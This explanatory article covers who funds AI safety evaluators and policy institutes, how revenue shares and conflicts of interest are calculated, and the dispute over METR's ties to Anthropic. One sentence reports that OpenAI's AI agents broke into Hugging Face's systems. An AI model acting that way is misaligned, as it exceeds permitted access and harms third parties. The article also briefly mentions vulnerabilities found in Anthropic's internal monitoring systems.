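# Disclosing who funds AI safety and policy research: revenue share and influence

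## Who pays for AI safety and policy research, and why disclosure matters

Funding disclosure is the practice of stating publicly who pays for a piece of work, and on what terms. In AI safety and policy research, it concerns organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities, study how to make them safer, or advise governments on how to regulate them. Some of their money comes from *interested funders*, people or bodies that stand to gain or lose from what the organisations find, such as companies that build AI models, employees who own shares in those companies, and philanthropists who have invested in them. An organisation can name its interested funders and calculate what percentage of its revenue each one supplies. That percentage is easy to compare across organisations, but it is much less clear whether it shows how far a funder can influence the work.

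### Recipients

Evaluators test AI models, often shortly before release, and sometimes also assess developers' safety practices. Donors committed $71 million to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator, over six months of 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. METR takes no money from AI developers and no donations from their employees, though developers do give it free tokens, the units they use to measure model use. LMArena (2026), a commercial evaluator that compares models using feedback from millions of users, sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By December 2025, customers were using the service at a rate worth more than $30 million a year.

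Technical research nonprofits study how AI systems work, how they fail and how fast they are improving. One of them, FAR.AI, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, enough to plan to double its research staff of 15.

Academic centres do similar work inside universities, so donors must satisfy two sets of rules. Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy*, for instance, requires both the institute and the university to approve a donor's wish to stay anonymous, and the institute turns down gifts or conditions that might compromise its independence. Donations to academic centres can be small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, gave $170,000 to a responsible AI lab at Cornell University in 2025, according to the list of grants in Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation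 & Threat Research (METR)*.

Policy institutes write proposals for lawmakers and companies. Miles Brundage launched one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in January 2026 after seven years at OpenAI. It argues for outside audits of AI developers but does not carry them out. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would pay 14 staff for two years.

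These categories overlap. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and FAR.AI is setting up a governance team. To understand what a funder might care about, readers need to look at the particular piece of work as well as the type of organisation.

### Sources of money

AI developers fund outside research through grants, contracts and *in-kind support*, meaning goods or services such as free model use. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not affect how the fund chooses projects.

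Employees of AI developers give as private individuals. AVERI has accepted gifts from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, provided they were not executives, but Kahn's report gives no separate figure for these gifts. Much larger sums may follow, because all seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so the same holdings would now be worth roughly two and a half times as much, before any dilution. Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety groups, but even a small fraction would be large compared with the budgets described above.

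Several nonprofits rely mainly on foundations and other grantmakers for funding. The largest entry in Epoch AI's *Funders* is a $22,732,096 grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's own largest funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so it is an *intermediary funder*, meaning that it passes money from its own funders to other organisations.

Pooled funds are intermediaries that mix money from several contributors. One is the Alignment Project, which is also an example of government funding because the UK's AI Security Institute runs it. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the total as £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries. The backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charitable funders, and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon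 Web Services. The announcement gives the size of OpenAI's contribution but not the UK government's, so grant recipients cannot tell from it how much of their grant is public money. Governments also buy services directly. METR says a small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

Funders other than AI developers can also have a stake in the research they support. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI systems and wants auditors to check that companies meet them. More auditing would help its business. That is no reason to think AVERI's proposals are wrong, but readers would want to know about the connection.

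### A tie, a dependence and an effect

A *conflict of interest* is a tie that could bias a judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would expect to bias it, whether or not it does. On this definition, saying that an evaluator has a conflict accuses it of nothing. *Influence* is a funder's actual effect on what an organisation studies, finds, publishes or leaves unsaid. *Revenue share* is a fraction:

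revenue share = money from one funder, or one class of funders ÷ the organisation's total revenue in the same period

The same arithmetic works for a fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million.

Debates about funding often conflate whether a tie exists, how much the recipient depends on it, and whether it changed the work. Epoch AI's published list makes ties easy to establish but dependence hard to judge. Epoch names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations it has worked with, and gives the year and subject of each engagement. It gives amounts for nearly all the donations on the list but none for its work with companies, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch states that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so developers must supply less than half, but how much less is unclear.

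No one could tell from the list whether the money changed the work. Epoch seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish, which is relevant evidence because it removes one way for a client to interfere. But Epoch might still have chosen different projects without those clients. To find out, someone would have to compare the work with what Epoch would otherwise have done, or at least with similar work by people who had no such clients.

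Neither a tie to an AI company nor a low share of revenue from AI companies is enough to show whether research results are tainted. METR takes no cash from AI developers, so its revenue share from them is zero. Yet it has written that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported. A revenue calculation would not capture that incentive, though METR's admission is not evidence that the incentive has ever altered a finding.

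### What disclosure is for

Disclosure helps readers decide how carefully to check a result. Many people learn of evaluation results second-hand, from the *system card* that a developer publishes with a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and some of the rest came from evaluators that take money from the developers they help to assess. The study also found that a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for the outside work, a concentration greater than chance would produce.

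When funding is this concentrated, two evaluators who reach the same verdict may share a main funder. The second verdict then adds somewhat less evidence than it seems to, because the same pressure might have acted on both. Readers can account for this only if both evaluators name their funders. The study's map is limited in the same way, because it could include only what evaluators and funders had chosen to disclose.

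Regulators also need this information. They learn about AI systems largely through public leaderboards, technical reports and audits, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes, so any bias in those sources reaches them too. They may also have to decide who is fit to act as an assessor, and when someone with a conflict of interest must stay out of a piece of work (*recusal*). In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that covers recusal, access to models, and pay that depends on the result.

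Campaign finance law in the United States is partly meant to let voters know who is trying to sway them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, for not being open about its donors. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. The group passed at least $5.5 million to political committees that do spend on elections, so that money must have come from donors it has not named. A legislator briefed by a policy institute with anonymous backers has much the same problem as voters who don't know who is funding a campaign.

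Disclosure also benefits the organisation itself, mostly through the preparation it requires. To publish an accurate statement, the organisation has to record who gave what, ask donors where they work, and read its own contracts for conditions. Doing this early gives it a chance to resolve a conflict by refusing the money or moving a staff member to another project. METR's stated policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the ones that remain. Publishing figures also lets outsiders check whether an organisation keeps its promises about funding. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual total and commits to disclosing what fraction comes from consulting for them.

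One reason to let organisations with conflicts of interest do this work is that there are few others. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, pointed out that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A rule against ties to developers would exclude many of the people with the necessary skills. Disclosure lets them work while others monitor those ties, although it does not remove the conflict.

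### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluation was a small and little-known activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published that January, described the organisations specialising in it as nascent and located all of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document at the White House pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic had already announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work as embedded evaluators, with access close to that of Anthropic's own employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

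Lawmakers were beginning to rely on the same small group. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, and California's frontier AI law requires large developers to report how far third parties took part in their risk assessments. In the United States, Fathom, which helps fund AVERI, has promoted bills that would give "independent verification organizations" a formal role.

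Growing reliance on AI safety organizations has led to more questions about who funds them. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" A social media post alleging that METR's philanthropic funding traces back to a fortune partly held in Anthropic shares drew nearly five million views.

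Anthropic's updated safety policy of February 2026 recommends that developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, observed that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic and no contract with it could meet the requirement as written and still depend on the company's staff for its budget.

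### Forty per cent and three per cent

Suppose a research institute has revenue of $10 million a year. One AI developer gives it $4 million, or 40%, with no conditions. Another pays $300,000, or 3%, for a single study, under a contract that lets the developer veto publication.

The larger donor has no formal power. Some organisations prefer corporate money on these terms. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says the organisation treats its primary corporate funding as general support, tied to no project, so that companies do not gain undue influence over its agenda or programmes. But the $4 million pays salaries, and if it stopped, the institute would probably have to dismiss staff. The director knows this when deciding whether to start a project that would embarrass the donor, even if the donor never mentions it. The director may also ignore the risk, or another funder might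 step in within months, and in either case the 40% figure would overstate the danger.

The smaller funder's influence takes less guesswork to identify. The developer has *editorial control* over the study it funds, which is the power to approve, change, delay or block what the institute publishes, so it can block publication if the results are unfavorable. This control doesn't extend to the institute's other work, which lies outside the contract. The developer has this power even though losing its $300,000 would hardly hurt the institute.

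The first developer provides thirteen times as much of the institute's revenue as the second, and that correctly reflects how much more the institute stands to lose from offending it. But the second developer may well have more influence over whether an unwelcome result is published. FAR.AI's policy addresses each problem separately. Its 10% cap would rule out the $4 million gift, and the organisation's insistence on keeping the right to publish non-confidential findings is aimed at contracts like the $300,000 one. A disclosure rule that covered only funders above 5% of revenue would reveal the gift but not the second developer's veto over publication.

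## Deciding which funders and ties count

Calculating a revenue share requires deciding whose money to count in the numerator. The answer can differ between reports, because the same funder can have a stake in one and none in another. The test METR gives its staff for their own potential conflicts works just as well for donors. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the instructions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. They tell staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

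### Developers, their employees and pooled funds

Payments from developers are the easiest case to decide. A developer gains from good results, loses from bad ones, and can take its business elsewhere. It has this interest even when it wants to hear about problems. For example, Epoch AI lists a 2026 audit of the data in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, among its work with OpenAI. An audit is meant to find mistakes, but developers also use benchmark scores to promote their models, so OpenAI has an interest in FrontierMath however strict it wanted the audit to be.

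Companies that build no models can have a stake too. Epoch has worked with two investment businesses, Bridgewater's AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. For Sequoia, it researched trends in scaling up reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good outputs. An investor may want an accurate forecast before its rivals have one. If it already owns AI shares, it would probably also like the public to hear that progress is fast. Epoch can't easily tell which motives a client has, so it makes sense to name the client and the subject, as Epoch does, so that readers can judge for themselves.

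Gifts in kind also belong on the list. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, values OpenAI's 2026 donation of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access at $120,000 in its donor list, *Financial Transparency*.

Gifts from developers' employees are harder to classify. The donors are spending their own money, and some may give to a safety group because their employer's technology worries them. But employees often own shares in the company, and a harsh report could lower their value. Senior employees may also have a say in which evaluators the company works with. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR has since become stricter, and now refuses any donation made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies.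 The words "at the direction of" matter because of donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity. The donor gives money or shares to the charity and later recommends where the money should go. A cheque from such an account carries the charity's name, even when an AI company's employee chose the recipient.

An organisation that treats gifts from a developer's employees as private money should still record any company match as a payment from the developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic employees had committed to donating shares that could be worth billions, and that the company would match them. By October 2026, about half of Anthropic's employees were taking part in a matching programme, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

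Rules about employees also don't cover people who have left a developer and kept their shares. A former engineer with $10 million of unsold stock has more to lose from a bad evaluation than someone who joined the company last month. Recipients would learn more by asking donors what shares they own as well as who employs them.

A developer that contributes to a pooled fund doesn't choose the recipients, so it is reasonable to treat its contribution as a weaker tie than a direct grant, though the fund's managers may still want the developer to contribute again. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project, and anyone with a grant from that fund can look this up. Contributors are often harder to identify. About $17 million for METR came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious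 Project* (2024). METR's list of supporters includes the initiative but not its donors, so readers cannot tell from the list whether any of those donors had invested in an AI developer.

### Investors who are also donors

If a charitable foundation owns shares in an AI developer, the size of its future grants depends partly on how well that company does, even though the foundation has no owners who could profit and its founders cannot take their money back.

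Some investors also give in their own names. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of the best-known donors to AI safety. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, names him as an investor in Anthropic. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 through a donor-advised fund in January 2025. He has also been the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave Epoch another $646,000 in 2026 and has recommended grants to METR. His investment gives him a financial interest in what Epoch and METR publish about Anthropic, even though someone who expects AI to be dangerous might reasonably both invest in a developer that promises to be careful and pay outsiders to check on it. Epoch's list of funders gives Tallinn's name and the amount but doesn't mention Anthropic. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, explaining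 a decision to stay away from Anthropic, mentioned a fear of "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech".

Donor-advised funds can hold a developer's shares directly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which summarizes the shareholdings in the company's prospectus, reports that such funds hold 4,621,120 Anthropic shares that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has an irrevocable right to vote. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, those shares were worth several hundred million dollars. The money is legally committed to charity, but its value rises and falls with Anthropic's. A fund set up by Reed Hastings, an Anthropic director, has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in shares.

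### The dispute over METR

On 14 September 2026, Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack author, accused METR of depending financially on Anthropic, the company it was about to inspect. Anthropic had just proposed taking in embedded evaluators, and METR was the obvious candidate. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and put the shares into Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna. Bass argued that Good Ventures pays for most of a network of safety organisations, largely through Coefficient Giving, that this network supports METR, and that METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a Congressional investigation.

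Forbes reported, according to Protos, that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated the stake's value at $500 million in November 2025 and later put its size at no more than 0.8% of the company. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion. Bass wrote that the stake was worth "more than $7.7 billion", which treats Forbes's upper limit as a minimum.

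The real figure is probably somewhat lower. A $500 million holding is 0.8% of a company worth about $62 billion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in March 2025, so Forbes seems to have used the valuation from when the couple gave the shares away. Anthropic has issued new shares several times since then, each time reducing the percentage of the company that existing holdings represent.

Moskovitz answered that the couple's shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". He thereby confirmed the first step in Bass's argument but denied that he would get richer from it. He didn't address Bass's main claim, which was about the foundation's budget.

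Bass also wrote that the stake made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets. The $7.7 billion stake equals 76% of that figure, but this compares a 2026 share price with an older balance sheet. If the whole stake is added to the $10.1 billion, it makes up about 43% of the new total. The true proportion depends on how much of the stake the filing already included and how the other investments have performed. Outsiders can't tell from the filing, which groups private investments into generic categories and doesn't name Anthropic. A large part of the endowment may well be in Anthropic shares, but nobody has shown that it is a majority.

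The next link is from Good Ventures to Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. He is right, but the link remains because Coefficient spends money from Good Ventures, which owns the shares.

The link to METR is the weakest. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on it. Either could still have given money, because the list ends with "many others" and includes several pooled funds that either could have paid into. A list of amounts by donor, including the donors to each pooled fund, would show whether they did.

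Bass's chain fits some other organisations much better. Coefficient has granted Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022. As of 2025, it also supplied most of the funding of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, as Tarbell acknowledges. METR's own page shows a more direct link to investors than Bass's chain does. There, METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is linked to Tallinn, who has a stake in Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences, which is linked to Eric Schmidt, who made his fortune at Google.

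Even if Good Ventures turned out to be a major donor to METR, METR would not need Anthropic to succeed. If Good Ventures' Anthropic shares became worthless, it would still have billions of dollars in other investments, many times what METR raised in 2026. But Good Ventures can give more when its Anthropic shares rise, and the organisations it supports know this. That gives them all some reason to want Anthropic to do well, though it is unclear how strong a reason.

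METR states in its conflict policy that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". If that is accurate, the payroll claim is literally false. METR's *Updates* also include a report on vulnerabilities that a staff member found in Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. This is only weak evidence against the idea that METR can't risk embarrassing the company, because a developer that invites such a test presumably expects it to find something.

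A more direct tie soon followed in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to its internal systems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's assessments, except for narrow categories of confidential information. The laptops and office space are in-kind support from the company under review, so they belong in an inventory regardless of what Moskovitz's foundation owns.

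A funder may benefit from a favorable or an unfavorable report, depending on which company is being examined. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in outside analysts, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's largest funder is Moskovitz, whose foundation owns shares in OpenAI's main rival. A damaging report on OpenAI would not lower the value of those shares and might raise it. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's work, but a disclosure that mentioned only ties to OpenAI would have left out this financial interest.

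Berger expects donations from AI fortunes to grow quickly. He told the news site Semafor that they could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, and it covers all causes, so the amount that would go to AI safety is unknown. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A stock market listing would make the shares much easier to sell. A foundation that sold its Anthropic shares would still have money to give but would no longer have a financial interest in the company, so recipients should ask such donors whether they still hold their shares.

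### The organisation's own investments and its people

An organisation can have a stake in AI companies without receiving anything from them. Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, and explains that gains would give it more to spend in scenarios where its work matters most, such as rapid AI progress. This creates a conflict of interest, because Epoch also publishes research on how fast AI is advancing, and its shares would probably rise if investors came to expect faster progress. The conflict seems weaker when Epoch compares two models, since a spread of AI stocks gives it little reason to favour either developer. Epoch is open about the policy, but readers would need the names and sizes of the holdings to judge how much the conflict matters.

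Many employers treat index funds differently from individual shares. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers individual stocks and bets on prediction markets, but excludes index and mutual funds. The exclusion is sensible because almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Google. Epoch's portfolio falls between the two, since it is diversified but deliberately includes AI stocks.

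Policies also differ on whose interests count. ETR, an American research nonprofit, requires staff to report the financial interests of spouses, domestic partners and dependent children. ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* also covers people based on their role in a study rather than their job title, so that a junior analyst with real control over the results isn't overlooked. Coefficient Giving asks its grant investigators to list a wider range of relationships, including close friends, previous employers and professional mentors, and to update their lists at least once a year. Its lawyers then recommend how to handle each conflict, which may mean telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or recusing the investigator.

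The best-known family tie is Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. While moving into work on AI safety standards, he answered questions about the conflict of interest on a public forum, where he wrote that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, that the pledge was not legally binding, and that she had made no such pledge for her OpenAI shares. He also wrote that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he wasn't sure people knew, and that he might limit himself to an advisory role with no formal powers.

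This was more detail than most people give, but it reached only those who met him or read the forum. Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing disclosures of staff relationships in 2017, so someone who came across one of its grants would have had to learn about the marriage elsewhere. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and the prospectus includes his options and stock units in his wife's holding of about 241 million shares.

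A pledge to give shares away reduces the owner's personal gain from a rising share price. But people who have promised 80% of their wealth to causes they care about usually still want the price to rise, because those causes would then receive more money.

Former jobs and friendships are harder to handle. In November 2026 Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of ties between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and has worked for OpenAI, a Georgetown University research centre and Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have supported METR. Another is a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman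 summarises the pattern by saying that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three.

Friendship and shared beliefs can affect an evaluator's judgement without any payment. Researchers who have spent years in the same circles as a developer's safety staff may trust them too easily, or may worry about the same dangers and neglect others. Tracing funding would not reveal this. But such ties have no natural limit in a field this small. If almost every evaluator is two or three steps away from almost every developer, a map of ties doesn't help readers choose between evaluators. It can also mislead, since a former employee may be a company's harshest critic. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build his map and asks readers to report errors. His point is mostly about the field as a whole. He doubts that the public will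 accept such a closely connected group as independent, even if every member is honest.

An organisation can track the most important of these ties by keeping a short record for each person with a say over a piece of work, including board members. The record would list any shares in developers that the person or their household owns, any close relatives who work for a developer, and any jobs the person has held at developers in recent years.

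### How far back to trace

The simplest rule is to stop at the legal donor, the body whose name is on the payment. Recipients can apply it without investigation. It also respects a legal boundary, since a charity's money must go to charitable purposes. Tracing the money further back soon becomes guesswork, because even Good Ventures' tax filing does not name its private investments. A stock market listing may not reveal an investor either. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, but American rules require a prospectus to identify directors, senior executives and holders of more than 5%, so an investor with 0.8% need not appear. Many large foundations also got their money from technology companies at some point. If every such link counted, nearly every funder would be an interested party.

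MATS's accounts show why listing only the legal donors can mislead readers. In 2025 MATS received $11.8 million from Coefficient Giving through the National Philanthropic Trust, $3.6 million from Coefficient through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and $4.6 million directly from Good Ventures. A list of legal donors would show three apparently unrelated charities, with Good Ventures well behind the largest. But the whole sum, about $20 million, came from one foundation and the grantmaker closest to it. MATS avoids this problem by naming both Coefficient and the charity that passed the money on. An organisation that named only the charity could receive millions from a developer's employee without readers knowing.

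Bak-Coleman argues for following the money by asking how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors. He also mentions tobacco, linking to a statement on a foundation that Philip Morris funded. The comparison is fair for a charity that a developer funds, but less so for Good Ventures, which an outside investor endowed and Anthropic does not control. Such a foundation still has an interest worth disclosing, though a weaker one.

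What matters in the end is who can decide to stop paying, and whether that person or body would gain or lose from the findings. This suggests a rule that goes further than the legal donor but does not go on forever:

1. Find the person or body that chose to make the payment and will choose whether to renew it. Look past any charity that only passes the money on. For a pooled fund, include the main contributors as well as the managers.
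2. Ask whether they, or the endowment they spend from, currently have a stake in a company that the work could help or harm, including competitors of the company under review. Leave out index funds.
3. If they do, disclose the donor, the decision-maker and the stake, and stop there. Shares that they have already sold don't count.
4. If the donor won't say or the recipient can't find out, write "unknown" rather than leaving the entry blank.

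Under this rule, Epoch would add a note about Anthropic to Tallinn's gift, and both Epoch and MATS would add one to their grants from Coefficient. Moskovitz's past at Facebook would matter only if Good Ventures still owned shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and an AI developer. METR would have to ask the Audacious Project and its other pooled funds who their main contributors are, and whether any of those contributors own shares in AI developers. This would take more work than METR's current list, but it would address most of the reasonable points in Bass's complaint.

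The rule also covers arrangements that are not yet final. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations to nonprofits. Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares to the fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so if it gives money to an evaluator, the decision will have been Anthropic's, and the evaluator should list the gift as a payment from a developer.

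## Calculating a funder's share of revenue

A funder's share of revenue is its contribution divided by the organisation's total revenue. The calculation requires deciding whose money counts, whether to include free goods and services, which year a payment belongs to, and how to treat money promised but not yet paid. Two careful people can make different choices and get very different percentages for the same organisation.

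With in-kind support included, the formula is:

revenue share = (cash from the funder + value of its in-kind support) ÷ (the organisation's total cash revenue + value of all its in-kind support)

The funder can be a single body or a whole class, such as all AI developers. Any revenue counted in the numerator must also be counted in the denominator, and both must cover the same period.

### One evaluator, four percentages

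A hypothetical evaluator had revenue of $10 million last year. A foundation that owns shares in developer A gave $4 million, and employees of A gave a total of $2.5 million. Developer B paid $1 million under a contract. Governments provided the other $2.5 million. Developer A also gave the evaluator free tokens that would have cost $1.5 million, an amount that is not included in the $10 million.

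The table starts with the narrowest definition of interested money and widens it step by step. The last column includes only money connected to A.

| Money counted | All interested funders | A and its ties alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from AI developers | $1m ÷ $10m = 10% | $0 ÷ $10m = 0% |
| Plus gifts from A's employees | $3.5m ÷ $10m = 35% | $2.5m ÷ $10m = 25% |
| Plus A's free tokens | $5m ÷ $11.5m = 43% | $4m ÷ $11.5m = 35% |
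| Plus the foundation that owns shares in A | $9m ÷ $11.5m = 78% | $8m ÷ $11.5m = 70% |

The evaluator could truthfully say that it gets 10% of its revenue from AI developers. Readers would then worry about B, the only developer that pays it in cash, and would not know that far more of its support is connected to A.

The total for all interested funders helps readers judge whether the evaluator would hesitate to criticise the AI industry as a whole. However, it combines money from rival funders, who may want opposite results from the same report. Someone reading a report on one model therefore needs the figure for that model's developer and separate figures for its competitors.

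The jump from 43% to 78% is the most debatable step. It gives a dollar from the foundation the same weight as a dollar from B, although the foundation may keep only a small part of its endowment in A's shares. One could instead count the grant in proportion to that holding, so that a foundation with a tenth of its endowment in A would add $400,000 to the numerator instead of $4 million. But outsiders rarely know the fraction, and there is no particular reason to think that influence is proportional to it. It seems better to publish all four rows and let readers choose the one they find reasonable.

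Proportional counting makes more sense for pooled funds, because the calculation tracks actual money. A research group with a £500,000 grant from the Alignment Project could record about a fifth of it, £100,000, as coming from OpenAI.

### Putting a price on free tokens

Adding the tokens to the numerator but not to the total would give $5 million ÷ $10 million, or 50%, instead of 43%. This mistake is easy to make with American charities because many people take the total from Form 990, the annual return that most larger charities file with the IRS. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, charities should include donated property in their revenue but not donated services. Free use of a model that runs on the developer's computers looks much more like a service, so the total on the form probably leaves it out.

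The price to use is open to argument. If tokens with a list price of $1.5 million cost A only $500,000 to supply, valuing them at cost lowers the share in the third row from 43% to 38%. The list price is better for measuring dependence, since the evaluator would have to pay it if the gift stopped. It may still be too high, because people run bigger experiments when they don't pay for them. A model that the developer hasn't released has no list price.

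MATS lists free compute separately from cash and estimates the value of most of it, including $35,000 for Anthropic's credits in late 2024 and $100,000 for an award from Google in November 2025. The Google award equals about 0.5% of MATS's listed donations for 2025, so including it makes almost no difference. MATS gives no value for research grants from Thinking Machines, another AI company.

Evaluators are likely to use many more tokens. METR gives no dollar value for the "significant free tokens" it gets from developers. The best public clue is METR's (2026) report that an intruder spent three weeks using up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had granted for free. That is less than 1% of the $71 million that donors committed to METR over six months of 2026. But METR said it didn't notice the theft partly because its own work uses very large volumes of tokens, so its normal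 use is presumably substantial too. If tokens count as revenue, the share of METR's revenue that comes from AI developers is above zero, but outsiders can't calculate it.

### Which year, and what about promises?

Grants often cover two or three years, and American accounting rules can require a charity to record the whole amount as revenue in the first year. According to O'Reilly's *Case Study 5*, part of a textbook on nonprofit accounting, a charity records an unconditional gift as revenue when the donor promises it. A gift is conditional if the recipient must overcome a barrier to receive it and the donor can withhold or take back the money if the recipient fails. Conditional gifts become revenue only as the recipient meets the conditions, as the accounting firm KSM explains in *FASB clarifies scope and accounting guidance for contributions received and contributions made*.

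Suppose the foundation's $4 million is the first instalment of an unconditional three-year grant of $12 million, and the evaluator's other income stays at $6 million a year, so it has $10 million to spend each year. Its accounts would show $18 million of revenue in the first year and $6 million in each of the next two. Developers and their employees provide $3.5 million every year, so their share would appear to rise from 19% in the first year to 58% in the second and third. The foundation's share would fall from 67% to zero, even though the evaluator was still using its grant to pay salaries.

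Spreading the grant over the years it pays for gives a steady 35% for developers and their employees and 40% for the foundation. This is the better way to measure dependence, but readers can't check the result against a single year's accounts. They can check it against the total for all three years, because $10.5 million ÷ $30 million is also 35%.

Sources can disagree about the date of a grant, which changes the funder's share of revenue for a given year. Epoch AI lists $4,132,488 from Coefficient Giving under April 2024. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) gives the same amount an award date of February 2025 and says that it covers two years. The only other donation Epoch lists for 2024 is $80,000 from Sentinel Bio, so Coefficient supplied 98% of that year's listed donations by Epoch's date and none by Good Ventures' date. Using the later date would also raise Coefficient's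 share for 2025 from 86% to 90%.

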